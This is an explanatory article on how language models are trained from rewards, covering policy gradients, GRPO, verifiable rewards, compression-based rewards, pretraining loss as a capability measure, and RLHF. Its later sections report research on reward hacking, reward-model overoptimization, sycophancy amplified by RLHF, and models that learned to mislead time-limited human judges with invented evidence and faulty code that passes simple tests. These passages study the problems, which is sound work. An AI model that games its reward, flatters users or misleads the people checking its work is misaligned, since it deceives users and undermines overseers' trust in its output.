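# Feedback signals in unsupervised reinforcement learning for language models, compared with human feedback and self-supervision

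## Rewards, labels and how a language model learns from them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it after a first phase in which the model learns to predict existing text. The score, or reward, has usually depended on people. They may compare the model's outputs and pick the one they prefer, or they may work out the right answer to a problem in advance so that a program can check the model's answer against it. Unsupervised reinforcement learning refers to attempts to produce the reward without this human work.

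Training without human labels needs another source for the score that separates good outputs from bad ones. Compression-based training uses existing text. The model writes something, such as a line of reasoning or a summary, and a program measures whether a real passage becomes easier for the model to predict with that writing in its context. The method is named for compression because text that is easier to predict takes less space to encode. People wrote most of these passages for other purposes, and nobody has to grade the model's output.

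### Text as a string of probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. These probabilities depend on the model's weights (written θ), which are billions of adjustable numbers that training changes.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. If a model assigns 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens of a short sentence, the sentence has probability 0.1. For a page of text the product is close to zero, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which gives the text's log-probability. With base-2 logarithms and the sign reversed, that sum is the text's code length, the number of bits it takes to store the text using that model.

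A language model writes by sampling a token from its predicted probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it writes output y after prompt x. A reward is a number that training assigns to one sampled output. Many outputs begin with a chain of thought, which is text the model writes before its answer. The answer can depend on the chain of thought because the model predicts each token from the tokens before it.

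### Two routes to the weights

In supervised learning, the correct token is available. If a model gives a probability of 0.25 to the token that actually comes next in a book, the training program uses calculus to find how a small change to each weight would raise the logarithm of that probability, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) write the quantity to maximise as the sum, over all positions t in a text, of log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θ). Nobody has to annotate the book because its own next token serves as the label, so researchers usually call this first phase self-supervised pretraining.

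Reinforcement learning does not give the model a correct token to learn from. The model samples an output, which may be thousands of tokens long, and receives a single number as its reward. That number does not show which token was wrong or what should have replaced it. The reward also cannot be differentiated with respect to the model's weights when it comes from a person's judgment or a program that compares two strings.

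Developers accept a signal that carries so little information because, for much of what they want from a model, no correct text exists. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) gives the example of a passage that contains a mathematics problem and its final answer but omits the steps between them. A model that learns to predict this passage has a target for the answer but none for the derivation. Reinforcement learning can train the derivation, because the model can sample its own attempts and training can score each one by the answer it reaches.

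### The policy gradient and the advantage

The way around the missing slope is to differentiate the probability of the output and leave the score alone. The method goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, and its present form is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ A ∇log π(y|x) ]

J is the expected reward, and ∇ marks the direction in which to move the weights. E is an average over prompts x and the outputs y that the model samples for them. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on human feedback, explains that ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes the output more likely, and that the number multiplying it measures how good the output was. That number is the advantage, A, which makes the output more likely when it is positive and less likely when it is negative.

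The reward needs no derivative because only the model's output probabilities, π(y|x), depend on the weights. Expected reward is the sum of π(y|x) r(y) over all possible outputs, and the derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π. The derivative of the sum is therefore the average of r(y) ∇log π(y|x) over outputs sampled from the model, which a training program can estimate from a handful of samples.

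The A in the formula is the reward r from this derivation minus a number called a baseline. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled output, subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average update, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to one and the baseline's effects cancel on average. Without a baseline, if every reward were positive, each update would push up the probability of the sampled output, even a bad one, and the differences between outputs would emerge only after many samples. Williams proved that with any such baseline the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward. His theory gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another, though he noted a general belief that comparing each reward with a running average worked better.

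For language models, a common choice was to train a second network to predict the reward and use its prediction as the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, works this way. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the second network is typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average.

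Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model writes four solutions, and only the first reaches the correct answer, 408. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward gives an advantage of +0.75 for the first solution and −0.25 for each of the others. GRPO then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, giving about +1.73 and −0.58. The update makes the correct solution more likely and the three wrong ones less likely.

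If all four solutions had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the reward would have contributed no gradient, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. A prompt is therefore useful only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on it. GRPO also gives every token in an output the same advantage, whatever that token contributed, as *FIPO* (2026) points out. If the correct solution included an irrelevant formula before the answer, the update makes both more likely. The group average is also not quite an independent baseline, because it includes the output under comparison. This shrinks each advantage by a factor of 1 − 1/G in a group of size G. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) multiplies by G/(G − 1) to undo this. In the example, before any division by the standard deviation, the correction changes the first solution's advantage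 from +0.75 to +1, which is its reward minus the average of the other three.

GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model's probabilities and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Both measures are meant to keep training stable. Yang and colleagues treat them separately from the source of the reward, which is useful because the same optimiser can use rewards based on a human verdict, an exam answer or a page of Wikipedia.

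Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are more similar than they first seem. *DeepSeekMath* describes both with one formula, in which the gradient of a text's log-probability is multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, people select the text and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes the text and the coefficient is calculated from the reward, so it can be negative. Reinforcement learning can therefore directly lower the probability of text the model has just written, while supervised fine-tuning can only directly raise the probability of the text it trains on.

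### Verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the common method for teaching models to reason. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. It kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model fitted to human comparisons scores the output, but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the output. The function may compare a final number with a known answer or run code against tests.

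*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and sampled 16 outputs per question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose.

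The scale of reinforcement learning has since grown considerably relative to pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts its computing time at about 5% of pretraining's for DeepSeek-R1 and more than 1.7 times pretraining's for Beam, a model from October 2026. RLVR still needs tasks that come with something to check answers against, and Dong and colleagues see the scarcity of such data as its main constraint.

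Ordinary text can be used to reward a model for its predictions. Dong and colleagues hide the continuation of a passage, have the model write a chain of thought and then guess the next token, and give a reward of 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 if it does not. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use a graded reward, which is how much more log-probability the model assigns to the real next token with its chain of thought in context than a slightly older copy of the model assigns without one. They could have differentiated the log-probability of the real next token directly, as pretraining does. Instead, they treat it as a fixed score and update the model only through the tokens of the thought, so the training directly reinforces the choice of what to think before predicting.

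### What "unsupervised" can mean

Writers apply the word to at least three conditions, and a method can meet one of them while failing another.

In its weakest sense, "unsupervised" means that nobody labels outputs for the training run itself. Training can meet this definition while using a reward model previously fitted to human comparisons, or an answer key from a textbook. R1-Zero also meets it. DeepSeek accurately presents R1-Zero as learning to reason without human-labelled reasoning, but every accuracy reward relied on a reference answer or a set of tests.

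*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses "unsupervised" in a stricter sense, for rewards that do not rely on ground-truth labels such as reference answers. Such rewards include those computed from unlabelled text, as well as confidence rewards, which come only from the model's own probabilities or from agreement among its own samples.

In the strictest sense, "unsupervised" means that the reward contains no outside information. Confidence rewards meet this definition, at least if we ignore the prompts. Corpus-based rewards do not, because they score an output against existing text. He et al. describe this text as a latent ground truth, independent of the model's internal state. A model that predicts the text badly gets a low score, however confident it was.

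It is debatable whether corpus-based rewards avoid reference answers, since Dong and colleagues themselves call the actual next token the ground truth. The sensible distinction seems to be that a corpus contains continuations, which nobody wrote as answers to a question put to the model. Terminology also varies. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* uses "supervised pretraining" for next-token training on an unlabelled corpus, which most researchers call self-supervised. Dong and colleagues call their reward intrinsic, while He and colleagues classify the same reward as external. Both labels are defensible, because the learner can compute the reward without asking anyone, but the information in it comes from outside the learner. Checking where the information comes from is safer than relying on the label.

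Much of the signal in corpus-based rewards comes from people. Yang and colleagues' scale of receding supervision tracks how much people must keep supplying during learning, and they note that human-made goals, data and tools can still be present. Dong and colleagues, for example, used a corpus of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, drawn from sites where enthusiasts write them up. They began with a model already trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned from answer keys. Nobody labelled anything for the new run, but the tokens the model had to predict included solutions that people had written out in full.

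## Why next-token prediction is a form of compression

A compressor replaces a text with a shorter string of bits from which a program can recover every character. It saves space by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text, so it needs a prediction of what comes next. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities determine the length of the code.

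### From probabilities to bits

One binary digit can distinguish two equally likely possibilities, and three can distinguish eight, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A token with probability 1/2 therefore takes 1 bit to encode, and a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. In general, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Doubling the probability assigned to the token that comes next shortens its code by one bit.

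A model that gives one token a shorter code has to give others longer codes. For a receiver to know where one code ends and the next begins, no code may be the beginning of another. This rule limits how many codes can be short, because the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all codes, where ℓ is a code's length in bits, cannot exceed 1. A 1-bit code uses half of that total, and a 3-bit code uses an eighth. Probabilities also sum to 1. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that every such code implies a set of probabilities, and every set of probabilities defines a code.

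Coding each token separately wastes space because each code must be a whole number of bits. A token with probability 0.8 ideally needs 0.32 bits, but no code is shorter than 1 bit. Arithmetic coding avoids this waste by encoding the whole text as one number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides that range into segments, one for each possible first token, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. It keeps the segment of the token that actually occurs, divides that segment in the same way for the second token, and so on to the end of the text. Then it sends just enough binary digits to identify a number inside the last segment. The decoder runs the same model, draws the same segments, and recovers each token by finding which segment contains the number.

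If the tokens of a three-token sentence have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the segment shrinks to a width of 0.5, then 0.125, then 0.1, and the ideal code length is 1 + 2 + 0.32 = 3.32 bits. If the last segment runs from 0 to 0.1, the four binary digits 0000 are enough, since every binary fraction that begins with them is below 0.0625. Rounding to whole bits happens once per text instead of once per token. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) puts the excess over the ideal at a couple of bits for long texts.

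The ideal cost of a text X with T tokens is the code length

L(X) = Σ −log₂ P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

and the loss that developers minimise in pretraining is L(X)/T, the average code length per token. They usually compute it with natural logarithms, which multiplies every value by 0.693 and leaves the best weights unchanged. The link between prediction and code length goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. For large language models, the usual reference is *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Delétang and colleagues, whose general approach Greene follows in his own measurements.

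### Compressing text the model has not seen

Greene compared three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with the standard compression programs gzip and zstd on three texts. Two of them, a megabyte of English news from 2026 and Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on artificial intelligence, appeared about a year after the models, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. The third was James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which Greene chose for its density of meaning. He measured the results in bits per byte of the original file, so an uncompressed text scores 8.

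| Compressor | 2026 news | Encyclical | *Finnegans Wake* | 2026 news, weights counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 | 3.03 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 | 4,801 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 | 32,001 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 | 112,001 |

The largest model compressed the news to about a fifth of the size that gzip did. Gzip looks for repeated strings and common symbols, whereas a language model can also use grammar and facts about the world. Every compressor did worst on Joyce's novel because its invented words are hard to predict, even though the novel is old enough that it could have been in the Qwen models' training data.

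The last column accounts for the size of the model, which the other columns leave out even though the file can't be decoded without it. Even the smallest Qwen3 has 600 million weights, which take up 600 megabytes at one byte each, while the news text it decodes is only one megabyte. If the decoder's size weren't counted, a program could store the whole text in its own code and the compressed file could be empty.

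### Paying for the model

The length of a two-part code is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data using that model. Under the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor, the best model is the one with the smallest total. A more complicated model is therefore better only if its predictions shorten the description of the data by more bits than the model's own description adds.

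The weights have a fixed size, so whether the model compresses better than zstd once they are counted depends on the amount of text. Qwen3-0.6B saves about 1.67 bits per byte over zstd on the news, and its weights take up 4.8 billion bits. The savings would equal the size of the weights at about 2.88 gigabytes of similar text.

The number of bits needed to send a model also depends on how one describes it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) gives the total for model and data as −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X; h), where h is the model, Y the data to send and X whatever the receiver already has. The term α(h) is a probability that sender and receiver assign to each possible model in advance, so choosing it means choosing a code for the weights. One byte per weight is a crude choice, since researchers have often compressed trained networks a great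 deal. The ideal would be the length of the shortest program that computes the same function, its Kolmogorov complexity, but no algorithm can find that length in general. Shaw and colleagues proved that trainable objectives for Transformers, the usual design of language models, can approach the ideal as the models' resources grow. On a small algorithmic task, though, standard training from random weights failed to find the simple solution that their objective favoured.

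Prequential coding gets around the problem by never sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of text with its model, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train on that batch in exactly the same way, which leaves them with identical, slightly better models for the second batch. The cost is

L = Σ −log₂ P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θₜ₋₁) + c

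where θₜ₋₁ are the weights before the model has trained on xₜ, and c is the size of the training program. If one plots the loss at each step of a training run that uses each text once, this sum is the area under the curve.

Suppose a model trains on three batches of a million tokens each, and its loss is 10 bits per token on the first, 4 on the second and 2 on the third. Sending the batches takes 16 million bits. If the finished model could encode all three at 2 bits per token, or 6 million bits, the other 10 million were needed because the model made its earlier predictions before it had learned the patterns. Yang, Shi and colleagues call this difference the regret. It corresponds to the bits used to send the weights in a two-part code, because a receiver who has decoded all the batches also has the trained model.

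Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, combined the two ideas to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia into 105.39 megabytes, or about 0.84 bits per byte, including the decoder and the starting weights. This took second place on a benchmark that has run for more than 20 years. He first trained a small model of 34 million weights and compressed it to 4.33 megabytes, about one bit per weight. Its layers initialize a larger model of 163 million weights, which keeps training as it compresses the file. The decoder repeats this training, so the larger model's final weights don't have to be stored. At one byte each, they would have taken up more space than the entire compressed file.

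### Compression without a reward

Pretraining achieves this compression without reinforcement learning. The text already exists, so the training program differentiates the text's code length directly, without sampling an output or computing a reward. Calling the negative code length a reward would not change the calculation.

Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the model has to write something, such as a chain of thought, before anyone can measure the code length of the passage it has to predict. "Compression" therefore describes what a method tries to minimise, but not how the weights are updated. A compression reward has little to offer if it only trains a model to predict plain text, because pretraining pursues the same goal with a more detailed and less noisy signal.

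### Does better compression mean more intelligence?

Matt Mahoney, who runs the benchmark on which tufazip competed, has argued since at least 2009 that compression is a measure of intelligence. Knowing spelling, grammar, facts and the relations between them makes the next word easier to predict, so a compressor that captures more of them produces a smaller file. The Hutter Prize pays people to compress Wikipedia for the same reason. However, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and François Chollet defined it in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Under either definition, whether compression tracks intelligence is an empirical question.

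In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues found that language models' average benchmark scores correlate closely with how well the models compress outside text. Some theory also explains why compression should help with new cases. Yang, Shi and colleagues proved that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret limits the description length of the trained weights. That description length in turn limits, with high probability, how much worse the network does on new data than on its training data. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small labelled images, regret and this gap in performance had correlations above 0.9. These were image classifiers, however, and doing almost as well on new data as on training data is a much narrower achievement than competence across many tasks.

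The link between prediction and compression took on practical importance in late 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) described modern AI as mostly a way of using what comes from training a compressor on a very large dataset. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses and proposed that developers use pretraining loss, among other measures, to agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

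His figures are log-perplexities, or average losses per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that they use natural logarithms and stresses that they measure prediction, not success at tasks. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. That is a fall from about 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token. Most of this fall is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that.

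The figures are hard to compare between companies because each company measures loss on its own data, and loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. If one model splits a text into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 500, and both need 1,000 bits for the whole text, the first has a loss of 1 bit per token and the second has a loss of 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Measuring loss in bits per byte, as Greene does, would remove the dependence on token length but not on the choice of data. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki's post acknowledges the difficulty of comparison and three other weaknesses: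 the measure is remote from evaluations that developers can act on, it ignores progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

Progress outside pretraining is the most damaging of these for equating compression with intelligence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but pointed out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one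 scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capabilities but not a ceiling.

A larger comparison suggests that the measure misses about half of recent progress in open models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's loss, which together account for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text or other material instead of code, which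 is some evidence against the idea that newer models look better only because their developers trained them on more code. He is unsure whether the trend holds for the leading closed models.

Code length is a valid but incomplete measure of capability. Among models that have only been pretrained, it is a good guide to which is stronger. After reinforcement learning, two models with the same code length can differ greatly in capability, because the later training changes how a model uses what it has learned.

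Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that he thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, and so avoid a limit while giving up almost nothing. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero. Since −log₂ 0 is infinite, one Z in the test text makes the model's code length infinite, even though the model could be brilliant at everything else. This trick would lower the reward of a model trained to achieve a short code length. Such a model would gain from shortcuts that shorten the code, such as copying the text to be predicted into its own notes.

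Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining loss alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

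## Human feedback as a reward

A low code length shows that a model is good at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. If many people give the same wrong answer to a question, a good predictor should assign that answer a high probability. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI gave a similar reason for going beyond text prediction. It wanted models to give good answers rather than imitate human ones, and it warned that a model trained to predict what a person would say might make up facts when unsure.

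Human feedback ranks the model's own outputs by what people want, which is information that text alone lacks. People can give this feedback without writing a good answer or even defining one. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, points out that many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write as an exact reward function.

### From comparisons to a score

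RLHF usually starts with a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Lambert's example is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. In one answer, the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969". In the other, people built a special rocket, and two astronauts landed, walked around and came home safely. Most people would presumably pick the second. The dataset records which answer they picked, but not why.

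Developers then fit a reward model to many such choices. It is typically a language model altered to output a single number, r(y), for an answer y to a given prompt. The standard formula comes from work on paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns a difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a much higher score for a gives a probability close to 1.

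Suppose the reward model gives the child's version of the moon landing a score of 1.2 and the formal version 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the child's version is 69%. The training loss is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. If the person picks the child's version, the loss is 0.37, and the gradient widens the difference with a strength of 0.31. If the person picks the formal version, the loss is 1.17, and the gradient narrows the difference with a strength of 0.69. Less probable choices therefore change the scores more. If 69% of people prefer the child's version, the updates cancel on average when the difference is 0.8.

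A gap in reward reflects how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much they care. The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 5 to both answers' scores does not change the formula's result, so a high score does not mean an answer is good in absolute terms.

Fitting one score to each answer also assumes that people's preferences are consistent. If people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, no three scores can reproduce all three choices. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences do become circular when the material is complex. They also change during labelling, depend on how a question is framed, and combine several qualities that the reward model reduces to one score.

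### The penalty for drifting

In the last step, developers use a policy-gradient algorithm to train the policy on the reward model's score minus a penalty:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the answers y that the new policy π writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that the old model rarely wrote. The number β sets how large the penalty is for drifting from the old model.

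If the policy could take any form at all, this objective would have an exact solution:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The solution multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the original model writes only our two accounts of the moon landing, the child's version 20% of the time and the formal one 80%. With β = 0.4, the reward gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of the child's version by e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 65%. With β = 4 it rises only to 23%, and with β = 0.1 it exceeds 99%. An answer that the original model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that algorithms such as PPO approximate this solution when they run close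 to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

The same solution removes the need for a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can fit the policy's own probabilities directly to the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Lambert says it is far simpler and cheaper than the full procedure and reaches about 80% or more of the final performance.

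### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI's 2020 study provided early evidence that the procedure works on language. The company hired about 80 contractors to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In an earlier project, labellers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, so this time OpenAI trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with its own staff. It fitted a reward model to the contractors' choices and then trained the policy with PPO for a million episodes, each with one summary and one reward.

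Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those from a 12-billion-weight model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. They also preferred a 6.7-billion-weight model's summaries to those the Reddit users had written themselves about 70% of the time. Part of this advantage came from length, because the labellers tended to like longer summaries and the models learned to write up to the limit. Controlling for length reduced the figure to 65%.

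The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although the human comparisons covered only Reddit posts. With length controlled, labellers rated the larger model's news summaries above the human-written reference summaries. It had evidently learned something about summarising in general from the reward. Still, OpenAI's labellers gave the model's Reddit summaries a perfect overall score only 45% of the time, and the company stressed that the method can train a model towards a desired behaviour but can't determine what that behaviour should be.

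### Too much of a good score

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it can be badly wrong about answers unlike those it has seen. OpenAI tested this by varying the KL penalty and asking labellers to judge the resulting summaries. Beyond a certain point, the labellers judged the summaries to be worse as the reward increased. For a post by a man who wondered whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, a heavily optimised policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a string of abuse.

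*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied overoptimization by using a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled comparisons, a second reward model learned from those labels, and the gold model then scored a policy trained on the second model. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, and it seems to have done little more than limit how far the policy moved along the same curve.

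Removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied a formula from the earlier work to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and then declines. This curve fitted the results much better than a quadratic in the divergence.

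How far developers can safely optimise depends on how much preference data they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out an approximate limit by treating training as a search for the best of many random draws. If true rewards follow a bell curve, the best of n draws exceeds the average by an amount proportional to √(log n). A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so it can at most identify the best of those. Limiting the KL divergence to K also restricts the search to roughly e^K draws. The achievable gain therefore grows like the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

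Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the gold standard and increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain closely followed √(log M), which rises by only about 40% over that range, although the dataset becomes 500 times larger. A plain log M fitted almost as well in some settings, and slightly better in a few with noisy labels, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. They have not yet tested the relationship on human preferences.

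### Flattery

Over-optimisation can produce obvious nonsense, which developers will probably notice. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users when they need correcting, is harder to spot because users may like it. Shapira and colleagues used the formula for the optimal policy to determine when RLHF increases sycophancy. When a user states a mistaken belief in a prompt, the original model's possible answers can be divided into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. Training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones.

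A small difference in reward can have a large effect. Suppose a quarter of the original model's answers agree with the mistake, and each of these receives 0.4 more reward than any answer that corrects it. With β = 0.4, the odds of agreement are multiplied by e, and its frequency rises from 25% to about 48%. If the original model never agreed with the mistake, there would be no agreement to amplify. Under strong optimisation, a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can also make agreement more frequent, even when corrections score better on average.

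To find out how often rewards favour agreement with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers increased optimisation by sampling more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as their theory predicted. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing with false claims, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. However, this requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

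There is only fairly weak evidence that the people who make the comparisons are to blame for models' tendency to agree with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human choices. It subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

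The averages obscure large differences between datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement evidently depends a great deal on who the annotators are and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that even appropriate agreement in the data could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. Their findings are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, because optimising for a weak preference in the data can still produce a strong tendency in the model.

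### Work that people cannot check

Human judgement is also a poor guide when checking an answer takes more time or skill than the judge has. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two such tasks: answering questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and arguing for the answers, and writing programs. Human judges had three minutes to check each argument and ten minutes to check each program.

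After RLHF, the judges approved of the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but its correctness barely improved. On the reading questions, when the reward model was fitted to human evaluations of similar arguments, judges accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. On the programming tasks, the share they accepted rose by 18 points. Although nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

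This experiment provides limited evidence about current systems. The models had about 7 billion weights, and the programming reward used the two simplest tests for each problem as a stand-in for human judgement. Judges with more time would also have caught more errors. But more capable models take on harder work, which takes longer to check, so the underlying difficulty is unlikely to go away by itself.

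### Combining people, programs and AI judges

Developers now use human comparisons alongside other rewards. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models trained with a lot of RLVR are still trained with a lot of RLHF. Both can also be used to train models to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) does this for everyday requests, such as for a meal plan. It uses a reward model based on preferences because no program can check a meal plan against a correct answer.

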